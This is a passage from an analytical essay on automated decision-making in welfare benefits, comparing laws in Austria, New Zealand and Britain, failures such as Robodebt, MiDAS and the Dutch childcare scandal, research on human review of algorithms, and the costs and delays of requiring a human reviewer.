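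An earlier draft would have protected claimants better because it also gave them a right to opt out of automation at the start. In its comments on that draft, WKÖ called both the opt-out and the later objection "essential" guarantees. The government's bill kept only the objection. An opt-out would help people who already know that their case is unusual by sparing them the wait for a second decision.

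The bar association, the Österreichischer Rechtsanwaltskammertag, raised the problem of compensation. Austrian courts decide whether the state must pay for a wrongful decision by asking whether somebody acting for it was at fault, and the draft attributed automated decisions only to "the authority". A claimant evicted because of a software error might have to show that someone had approved or tested the program carelessly. The documented trial should give her some evidence, if she can obtain it.

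One of the critics' examples does not quite support their case. In July 2026, according to epicenter.works, a British judge found that the Home Office had refused a woman asylum by citing a policy document that seems never to have existed and that AI probably invented. But British asylum decisions go out in the name of officials. If an official approved this refusal, requiring a person's approval did not prevent the error.

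### New Zealand's broad permission

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 lets the Ministry of Social Development use automated systems for almost any benefit decision, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), an attack on the Act by the country's largest disability support organisation. Previously the ministry could automate only a few simple tasks. The Act does not require anyone to approve automation area by area. The systems are rule-based and use data the ministry already has.

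Parliament introduced and passed the Act in a single day, 28 May 2026, using a procedure that skips the select committee and public submissions. It took effect on 1 July. The Human Rights Commission warned that Parliament had missed the step that would have tested the safeguards. Austria's bill, by comparison, drew 35 submissions during an official consultation.

The government has promised that automation will handle only "straightforward" decisions, that people will be told when the ministry has used it, and that a person will review any decision they challenge. An Automated Decision-Making Standard is supposed to guard against bias and error. CCS Disability Action objects that the ministry decides for itself what is straightforward, and that the standard is a ministry document which it can rewrite without asking parliament. These are good objections, because a claimant cannot hold the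 ministry to limits it is free to change. The promise of review by a person is more secure, since benefits law already lets claimants take most decisions to a review committee, but the claimant has to request a review, and doing so does not in itself restore her payment.

The argument about money is less convincing. The government expected the initiative to save NZ$157.9 million over four years, later raised that estimate by NZ$54.5 million, and told the public it would pay about NZ$55 million less in benefits. CCS Disability Action argues that a system designed to pay less cannot leave people's entitlements unaffected. But the added saving came from cutting one payment, Temporary Additional Support, and almost matches the expected fall in benefits. Most of that fall may therefore come from the cut rather than from automated refusals of valid claims. The ministry could settle the matter by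 publishing refusal rates for each benefit before and after automation.

The limits of a rule-based system are clearer in disability cases. CCS Disability Action describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop the ministry from sending automated notices about work opportunities to his wife, who has young-onset dementia. He reached staff, who agreed that the system was automated and hard to interrupt, but the notices did not stop quickly. Austria at least requires its authorities to be able to intervene. The New Zealand Law Society has recommended keeping opaque systems out of decisions on benefit entitlement, and the Law Commission is reviewing how government agencies use automated decisions. It would have been more sensible for parliament to wait for that review before passing the Act.

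### British officials by policy

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to decide a benefits claim if an official is responsible for operating it. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that a fully automated process with little oversight could break this rule, because nobody would really be taking responsibility. The argument is plausible, but the Act does not require the official to look at each claim.

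The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had about 24 million claimants in the year to August 2024. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the department had introduced 58 automated processes and that 38 were still running. They had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million hours of staff time. The average saving was about four and a half minutes per claim, which suggests that most of the processes did small clerical tasks and did not decide whole claims.

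Other tools select people for investigation. Since around 2022, a machine-learning model has given a risk score to people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and referred those with high scores to staff. The department's own analysis found significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, nationality, reported illness and whether the person had a partner. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to select existing claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions.

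This promise does not cover the selection of claimants, because being selected is not a decision on entitlement. But a selected claimant may have to produce bank statements and explain her spending, and the department can stop her payments if she fails to respond. Ministers could also drop the promise, because it is only a policy. English courts sometimes hold a department to a clear promise, but they usually let it change its policy for the future. If ministers dropped the promise, the safeguards for automated decisions in the 2025 data protection changes would apply, so the claimant would still have a right to human intervention, but only after the automated decision.

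Parliament could put the promise into law fairly easily, since the department says it is already keeping it. A short clause could require an official to decide before the department reduces or stops a payment, without interfering with automatic awards. The clause should also cover payments that stop because somebody has not answered a letter, since otherwise it would not protect the mother in hospital.

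### A counter or a telephone

A person who cannot use the internet may never get a decision on her claim if she can only apply online. Some laws therefore guarantee other ways of applying. American states must accept Medicaid applications online, by telephone, by post and in person. In Spain, individuals can generally choose whether to deal with public bodies electronically, and if someone lacks the means to identify herself or sign online, a public official can do it for her with her consent. In 2024 the Brussels region passed an ordinance requiring its public bodies to offer at least a counter, a telephone service and a postal address alongside their online services, unless this would be a disproportionate burden.

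Some of these laws do not guarantee contact with a person. A voice system could take a Medicaid application by telephone, so a rule meant to provide human contact should specify who answers. Spain's rule specifies a public official for people who need help signing. Austria's new law lets people apply in person, by telephone or through a chatbot, which may also advise them on procedure. An authority that offers a chatbot must tell users at the start about the other ways to get in touch. But objections to automated decisions must be in writing, so a woman who applied by telephone because she finds writing difficult would have to write a letter within two weeks to have a person decide her claim.

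Under the July 2026 amendments to Germany's administrative procedure act, authorities and the public should normally communicate electronically. Benefits offices mostly follow the social code instead, so the new default does not apply directly to most claimants.

In Britain, the Universal Credit regulations require people to claim online unless the department accepts a claim by telephone. The Equality Act 2010 requires the department to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can include taking a claim by telephone or visiting them at home. People who are not disabled but have no internet connection, or have never learned to use a computer, can claim by telephone only if the department agrees.

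## Whether an official's review improves an automated benefits decision

An official who reviews an automated decision can correct the facts of one claim, but rarely the rule that the software applies to every claim, because she usually has to follow it too. The mother whose Child Benefit stopped needed somebody to read her hospital letter. But no official handling a single file had the power to stop the Australian government from using the unlawful method that produced false debt notices under the Robodebt scheme.

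Four well-known failures involved both sorts of mistake.

| System | What an official with the file could have corrected | What she could not have corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | An estimated income that payslips contradicted | The policy of raising debts from estimates |
| MiDAS, Michigan | A fraud finding against someone who had never seen the questions | The policy of treating silence as fraud |
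| Home-care formula, Arkansas | A wrongly recorded answer about a patient's condition | The number of hours the formula gave for each set of answers |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A suspicion with no evidence behind it | The rule that a small mistake could cost a parent a whole year's benefit |

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's income determined that fortnight's payment. The tax office had records only of what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a year. For some years the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records, and a compliance officer had looked into each of the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies. In July 2016 the department launched an online system that took over parts of this work, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt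 raising and recovery system*. The system prompted people to confirm or correct their income. If they did not respond, or left gaps, it filled in an average from the tax data, the Ombudsman explains. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* describes the basic calculation as dividing a year's income by 26.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. Under the rules for the main unemployment payment at the time, a single person could earn A$104 a fortnight before losing any benefit. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned up to A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore have reduced a payment of roughly A$530 by A$522.60. Over 13 fortnights, the system would have calculated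 a debt of A$6,793.80, although she owed nothing.

The method worked only for people with steady earnings all year. Peter Whiteford points out in an article for Austaxpolicy that steady earnings were unlikely for anyone without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that data the departments already held contradicted the assumption of steady earnings. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

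An official who asked the woman for her payslips could have quickly seen the mistake, but the first letters did not give the compliance staff's telephone number. Putting an official back in the process would not have been enough, because in 2015, before the online system existed, compliance officers had followed instructions to use averages when people did not reply. An officer who followed those instructions would have produced the same false debt.

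The usual check on an automated system, comparing its error rate with that of the staff it replaced, also did not expose the problem. In about 20 per cent of cases, people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing once they had sent more information. The Ombudsman found this rate consistent with the earlier manual process, according to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*. But the figure covered only people who had cleared themselves, so it did not show how many of the remaining debts were based on an average because the person had not replied.

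Some reviewers identified the illegality. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Carney ruled against it as a tribunal member in 2017. A ruling cancelled only the debt in that case. The department generally did not appeal, so it avoided a published decision from the tribunal's higher level. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports the royal commission's finding that the coded rules would stay in place until a human changed them. The government conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019 and stopped relying on averages alone.

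The remedy has taken much longer. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments should arrive before the end of the year.

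The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions. Several of its other recommendations address faults that such a review would not fix. The Commission said the government should publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. It also said the benefits agency should listen to its front-line staff and tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise wider legal issues. Carney concludes that reforms since then have restored adequate ways for individuals to get redress, but have neglected harm that affects everyone in a system.

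### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system, MiDAS, that compared claimants' records with employers' reports and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have hidden income. It then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, but many people had stopped claiming by then and no longer checked their accounts. If they did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud by default, and the state could demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount.

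Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire proves that intention. A competent official should have noticed the lack of proof in almost any file. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and that 93 per cent of the 22,000 findings the state reviewed did not involve fraud.

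A later and fuller state review allows a rough comparison between findings made with and without human involvement. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made alone were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the difference may partly reflect which cases they saw. The difference still suggests that staff caught many false accusations. But nearly half of the findings they took part in were wrong, so a legislator could safely infer little from the fact that a human was involved.

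The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let victims seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Nurses without discretion in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid program pays carers to help disabled people live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to recommend weekly hours of care. The state then introduced a formula. The nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher reported her story in The Verge in 2018.

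The state had a reasonable motive, because nurses can disagree and people with similar needs should get similar care. Some people received more hours. But nurses, who used to decide the hours, now only collected evidence before the decision, so the nurse who knew Dobbs's condition could no longer act on what she knew.

Assessors could also make mistakes. One recorded that a person had no foot problems because their foot had been amputated. An official who compared the form with the patient could have corrected this. A separate fault, in how the software handled cerebral palsy, emerged only when the patients' lawyers questioned an expert who had helped design the formula. A nurse at Dobbs's bedside might have suspected that 32 hours was wrong, but she could not have found the fault without access to the code.

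In 2018 a state judge struck down the formula because the health department had adopted it without properly telling the public. The ruling helped everyone under the formula, including people who had never appealed. The ruling did not restore nurses' discretion, and the state replaced the formula with another assessment system the following year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model from 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. Having a nationality other than Dutch could raise the score. An official checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. This review could have improved these decisions, but Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the system gave the official no reason for selecting a family. The official had to look for something wrong without knowing what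 had raised the score, and might easily have treated the high score itself as grounds for suspicion.

The repayment demands that followed resulted mainly from how the authority interpreted the law, not from the model. It held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her small share of the childcare costs was entitled to nothing for the whole year, so a missing receipt for a few hundred euros could lead to a demand for tens of thousands. Officials applied this rule for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parents chosen by lottery instead of by the model would have faced the same demands.

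At least one official did object. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo about parents who had used one childcare agency. She concluded that the authority had treated them wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 there were more than 40,000 such parents.

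### What happens when officials see a score

The experiments are less discouraging than these failures, which might suggest that officials simply obey computers, as some doctors obey diagnostic software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands in which participants decided whether a school should renew teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that sometimes conflicted with it. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than those who believed it came from a human expert, either among members of the public or among 1,345 civil servants. If people trusted machines too much, they should have followed the algorithm more often.

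The second study, of 904 members of the public, found that people were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An official who does this will correct some of the software's mistakes, but not those that match her prejudices. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually alert to discrimination, so an office without a recent scandal might do worse.

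*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

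Nobody had told the Allegheny officials that the scores were faulty. But they had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that did not come from the score. A MiDAS reviewer who saw only a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire had no such evidence. The Allegheny result is therefore good evidence that a well-informed official can catch faulty scores, though these officials were deciding which families to investigate, not who qualified for money.

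In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a similar result from a randomised trial in child protection. Giving staff access to a risk score reduced the number of children later hospitalised because of maltreatment, but they estimate that letting the algorithm decide alone would have increased that number. The score seems to have helped by freeing staff to discuss information it did not include.

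Other recent work is less favourable to human review. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The participants followed advice from a discriminatory system as often as advice from a fair one. Discrimination is hard to see in one application because each refusal may look reasonable. An official reviewing a single file cannot make the comparison across hundreds of decisions that would reveal it.

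### Does requiring oversight protect bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most of them rely on people to judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong, an ability people have not shown. He also argues that such a policy can do harm even when the official tries hard, because a government can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. The system then stays in use, and the official takes the blame for mistakes that somebody else built into it.

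*Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) similarly objects that reviewers get responsibility without power. Clyde adds that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need automation, because those staff could make the decisions themselves. This goes too far, because a careful check of a well-organised draft can take much less time than writing one. But his point applies to any agency whose promised savings leave no time for the check.

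Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. In Australia, this process might have exposed the problem with Robodebt before the first letter went out, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. It would have achieved little if that advice had stayed secret, since ministers did approve Robodebt.

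One reply is that Green judges human reviewers only by whether they catch the software's errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other reasons to involve a person, such as dignity, which a reviewer might serve even if she misses most of those errors. These reasons are valid, but they don't justify a policy meant to ensure accuracy. Johann Laux responds more directly in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers will often fail and proposes designing oversight with that in mind, for example by having several people decide together and checking the overseers' work.

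The Allegheny study also counts against Green's argument, because the officials in it did notice when the algorithm was wrong. He can fairly reply that most agencies have never tested whether their officials do. His worry that human review makes a bad system look legitimate is harder to settle, but Robodebt survived for years with very little human involvement, so a government can defend a bad system without an official's signature. The strongest part of Green's argument is therefore his demand for evidence that review works.

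### Nevada's five-minute rulings

A person in Nevada who loses an unemployment benefits decision can appeal to a referee, who hears the evidence and writes a ruling. In 2024 the state's employment department said that this took an average of three hours and that Google's AI could produce a ruling in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The AI reads the hearing transcript and the documents, looks up the law and drafts a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the referee signs the draft or, if they disagree with it, revises it, and the department then looks into the discrepancy.

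Sources conflict on when Nevada began using its AI tool for unemployment appeals. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the chief information officer of the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation described the tool as already in use and said it had made the process four times faster. The department's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed a reduction of up to 75 per cent in turnaround time. But according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the department was still testing the tool on old appeals in March 2026, after poor accuracy had delayed it, and expected to introduce it within weeks. Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reports that the department had begun using it by September.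 The earlier figures therefore probably describe tests rather than rulings that claimants received.

The software also cannot have done much to clear the appeals backlog that built up during the pandemic. Gizmodo reported in 2024, before the launch, that the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 cases to fewer than 5,000.

The promised time savings depend heavily on how long the referee spends checking. The chief information officer put this at three to five minutes in 2025, and a spokesperson put it at 10 to 30 minutes in 2026. Even 35 minutes in total would be much less than three hours, but The Nevada Independent also reports that simple cases take as little as 10 minutes without AI. Checking those properly could take longer than writing the ruling from scratch. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would save the time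 it wanted only if the review was "very cursory".

The referee has one big advantage over a MiDAS reviewer: she has usually heard the witnesses herself. She may remember that an employer sounded evasive, which a transcript would not record. She can also recognise an invented fact if she reads the draft closely. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The department says it has fixed both faults.

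Nevada has not published how often referees change or reject the drafts. The contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct at least nine times out of ten. At that minimum, 1,000 appeals would include about 100 wrong drafts. If the referees changed only 20 drafts, at least 80 wrong rulings would go out under their signatures. To interpret a low override rate, the state would also need to know the tool's true error rate. It could estimate that rate by having other referees decide a sample of appeals without seeing the drafts. The award entry includes no such comparison, although it repeatedly presents the referee's final authority as the main safeguard.

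Nevada's courts normally accept a referee's findings of fact, so a claimant may be unable to overturn a ruling that rests on something the AI invented. State senator Dina Neal told Nevada Current that nobody had reviewed failures of the system or possible automation bias. She wants the legislature, which next meets in February 2027, to set standards. The committee's chair, Edgar Flores, said lawmakers had heard of people who lost their benefits and then could not reach a person during their appeals.

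### Errors in American food aid

Officials made mistakes long before they had AI, and the American food aid programme, SNAP, measures some of them. Its national payment error rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Blake. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of subtracting one from the other. If a state paid $100 million in benefits, but gave some families $8 million too much and others $2 million too little, its error rate would be 10 per cent.

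The 10.62 per cent rate is a rough measure of how well the whole system pays people who are already in it, when a public employee is responsible for each decision. It does not measure how often officials misjudge claims, because it also includes claimants' mistakes in reporting their income. Most payment errors are unintentional. The rate also leaves out people who qualified and got nothing, who are covered by a separate measure along with procedural mistakes. An AI system that wrongly refused a tenth of applicants would therefore be making a different kind of error, and possibly a much worse one.

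States now have a strong reason to reduce their error rates. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but a 2025 law will eventually require most states with error rates of 6 per cent or more to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost. Blake cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states could have to contribute, based on their 2025 rates.

Several states have bought AI to look for errors. Michigan's MiCARA checks cases before approval, using AI and written rules. In three months it made 17,500 checks and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per check. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives each potential error a risk score, so staff can start with the highest scores. Its supplier, SAS, reported that it helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada has said the system has not led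 to any wrongful refusals or delays. West Virginia expects to have the same software fully working by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

This may be a better use of AI than MiDAS was, because a flagged case goes to a person instead of leading straight to an accusation against the claimant. Catching a mistake before the first payment also spares the family from repaying the money later. But Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases. An eligibility specialist there still makes every decision. If she dismisses a flag and the family receives too much, the state's main error rate can rise, but that rate does not count families she turns away because she trusted a false flag.

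## What a required human costs

Employing eligibility specialists to decide food aid cases in Michigan costs money even when they agree with the software. Requiring a human also has other drawbacks, some of which affect people the specialists never meet.

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Staff time | The public body, and so taxpayers |
| Waiting | The patient or claimant in the queue |
| New errors, when a reviewer changes a correct decision | The person wrongly refused, or the public if it pays someone who does not qualify |
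| Care or awards that the same staff could have delivered | Other patients and claimants, who seldom know what they have lost |
| Unequal use of the right | People who do not know about it, or lack the time, health or confidence to use it |

### Counting the errors a reviewer removes

Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of the machine's correct decisions that she spoils by changing them. Then:

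net errors avoided per case = *e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*h*

Here is an example with invented numbers. Software gets 4 per cent of cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct decisions. Her review avoids a net 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0104 errors per case, or about one error in every 96 cases. If each review takes 12 minutes and her time costs £30 an hour, a review costs £6 and avoiding one error costs about £577.

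If she spoils 3 per cent of the correct decisions instead, the result is −0.0088. For every hundred cases, the agency then spends £600 and ends up with almost one more error than the software made alone. This might be hard to notice, because she would still correct two real mistakes per hundred cases and her supervisors could name the people she had helped.

With these numbers, review stops being useful once she changes more than about 2.1 per cent of correct decisions to wrong ones. The experiments with doctors and officials found reviewers on both sides of this kind of break-even point. If the software's error rate fell below about 2 per cent, even the more careful reviewer would introduce more errors than she corrected, unless she also improved. A law requiring her approval could therefore help people when it passed but harm them a few years later.

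A person could instead review decisions only on request. This example assumes that 3 per cent of people ask and that 30 per cent of the decisions they ask about are wrong, because people who ask often have a good reason. The more careful reviewer then avoids an average of 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.143 errors per review, at about £42 per error avoided.

| Per 100 cases (invented) | Review of every case, *h* = 1% | Review of every case, *h* = 3% | Review on request, *h* = 1% |
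|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £600 | £600 | £18 |
| Errors corrected | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0.96 | 2.88 | 0.02 |
| Net errors avoided | 1.04 | −0.88 | 0.43 |
| Cost per error avoided | £577 | None avoided | £42 |
| Errors nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

Review on request costs little because the people affected find the doubtful cases themselves. But nobody ever checks 3.1 of the 4 errors, so quoting only the £42 would leave out most of the people harmed by the software's mistakes.

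The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewer sees only refusals, each error she corrects gives somebody a payment she was owed, and each correct refusal she overturns pays somebody who did not qualify. At *h* = 3 per cent, a hundred reviews would correct two wrongful refusals and create about three wrongful payments. The formula counts this as a loss, but a legislature could reasonably accept it if it thought a wrongful refusal more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Similarly, in eye screening, an unnecessary referral takes up an afternoon and some of a specialist's time, while a patient whose disease is missed can lose her sight.

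High stakes alone don't justify requiring a reviewer. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators most want a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in such fields. The formula partly supports her. If every error does ten times the harm, each correction by the reviewer is worth ten times as much, but each error the reviewer introduces also does ten times the damage. Higher stakes do make it more worthwhile to find out whether the reviewer helps.

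The formula assigns no value to a conversation that leaves the decision unchanged, although the agency still pays for it. An agency should separately count the value of being heard. The formula also leaves out delay and the benefit when an official occasionally spots a fault that affects thousands of other files.

### What an official's time costs

Twelve minutes is short for a serious decision. According to the Social Security Administration's *FY 2025 Actual Performance*, the state offices that decide American disability claims completed 276 cases for each year of staff time, and the hearings offices completed 83. If a year has about 2,000 paid hours, that is roughly seven hours per case and 24 per hearing. If the hypothetical reviewer spent seven hours on each case at £30 an hour, each review would cost £210, and if she did no better than in twelve minutes, each error avoided would cost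 about £20,000. She ought to do much better with seven hours, but an agency would need to check this.

British figures suggest that a second look can be fairly cheap. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The minister Timms (2025) told Parliament in *Personal Independence Payment* that one reconsideration cost £82 in 2024–25. That covers the staff who handle the case and their local costs, but probably not everything the department spends on supporting them. The average social security appeal cost £1,091 in 2022, up from £257 in 2013, according to *£1,000 cost per benefits appeal is a massive money saver for DWP*, an article by the claimants' advice site Benefits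 and Work that quotes a justice minister. Total spending on appeals still fell, from £140 million to £101 million a year. The site attributes the fall to the compulsory reconsideration stage, where many people give up.

### Waiting for a person

The typical new PIP claim took 18 weeks from registration to decision in April 2026, up from 14 a year earlier, and the typical reconsideration took another 43 days, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*. Social security appeals took an average of 35 weeks in early 2026, almost double the 18 weeks of early 2013, according to IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* A claimant who waited this long at each stage would spend more than a year in the process, not counting the time she needed to prepare her case.

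In the United States she would wait longer. In the 2025 fiscal year, an initial disability decision took an average of 226 days, a reconsideration 241 and a hearing 284, slightly over two years in total. She might eventually receive back payments, but she would still owe rent while she waited.

Human decision-making doesn't account for all of these delays. Most of the 18 weeks for a PIP claim pass after the department refers the claimant for an assessment, so software that replaced only the final decision-maker might save very little time. People near the end of life, whose claims follow special rules, typically get a decision in four working days.

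Hiring can shorten waits. The median PIP reconsideration time fell from 87 days in October 2025 to 79 in January 2026 as the department added decision-makers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. By April it took about half as long. But in the United States, waits shortened while staff numbers fell. The average initial disability decision took 195 days in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, down from 230 in the same months two years earlier, although the Social Security Administration had 15 per cent fewer permanent staff. The examiners work for the states, which supplied 13,017 years of staff time in 2025 and expected to supply slightly less in 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *FY27 Budget Summary Table and Other Key Tables*. A legislature therefore cannot predict from staff numbers alone how much delay a new human requirement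 will cause.

People also have to wait to reach a human. Callers to the Social Security Administration's national number waited an average of 8 minutes in early fiscal 2026, down from 34 two years before, but a quarter of calls still went unanswered. The agency estimates that its service improvements have saved the public nearly 40 million hours of waiting (Social Security Administration, 2026), about as much time as 20,000 full-time employees work in a year.

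### Doctors in short supply

The United Kingdom needs another 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists to provide safe and effective care, a shortfall of 32 per cent, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The college represents radiologists, so it has an interest in a large estimate, but hospitals did miss the 28-day target for reporting on more than a million scans in 2024–25. During 2025, 22 per cent of patients waited longer than six weeks for a scan, against a target of 1 per cent. Hospitals spent £362 million that year on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to read scans. Almost four-fifths of the doctors who run radiology departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages.

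A rule that made radiologists check software would take time from their other scans. Suppose software cleared a million scans and the law required a radiologist to spend two minutes on each. That would take about 33,000 hours, or some 20 full-time posts if the radiologists did nothing else. Ten minutes on each would take nearly 100 posts. Even the larger figure is small compared with the existing shortfall of 2,313, but other scans would go unread while radiologists did the checks, and those patients would wait longer for their results.

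AI has not yet freed much of this time. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use it, most often to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it this way, 13 per cent told the college it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it and the rest saw no change. One radiologist complained of having to check the software's reading of stroke scans, often concluding that it was wrong and then explaining why in the report. Some of these tools were new, and departments may get faster with practice. Still, a hospital probably won't save much of a doctor's time if the doctor has to read every scan anyway. The large saving in the Swedish breast screening trial came from dropping the second reader for most women.

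### Who asks for a review

If the law offers review only on request, the cost depends on how many people ask. Between January 2021 and December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions made 3.6 million initial PIP decisions after an assessment and refused 46 per cent of the claims. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of 20 per cent of the decisions and appealed against 7 per cent. Even if every reconsideration request had come from someone who was refused, fewer than half of those refused would have made one.

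The department changed the award in 16 per cent of the reconsiderations it completed. Claimants won 65 per cent of tribunal hearings. As with Medicare Advantage appeals, the cases that reach a hearing are probably stronger, and the tribunal may see new evidence. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the department's reviewers miss many errors. A claimant who gives up after an unsuccessful reconsideration doesn't find out whether the reviewer missed an error in her case.

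American claimants seem somewhat more persistent. For every 100 initial disability decisions completed in fiscal 2025, the Social Security Administration received about 27 requests for reconsideration and 18 for a hearing. These counts cover one year and do not track the same people through the process. Disability payments are also many claimants' main income, which gives them a strong reason to continue.

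Review on request stays affordable because few people ask for it, so the agency has an incentive not to make asking easier. A clearer letter or a shorter form would bring in more people with good cases, but also more work. Asking is also hardest for some of the people who most need a review. A woman with severe depression may have an excellent case but be unable to open the agency's letter. Huq worried that undeserving people with money or education would win reviews, but it seems at least as serious a problem that some people with good cases never ask.

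### When a renewal has to wait for a person

Medicaid shows what can happen when routine awards depend on forms and staff. States paused most removals from the programme during the pandemic, and in April 2023 they began checking whether about 90 million people still qualified. Families USA's *Seamless Accountable and Fair* (2026) reports that an estimated 27 million lost coverage, seven in ten of them for procedural reasons such as a missing form. Many found other insurance or re-enrolled, but nearly a quarter became uninsured. Families USA campaigns for wider coverage, but official data also show that procedural removals are common.

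A state can renew people automatically, without the form, by using data it already has, such as food aid records. Nationally, the share of renewals completed this way rose from about 30 per cent to more than 55 per cent during the checks, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors.

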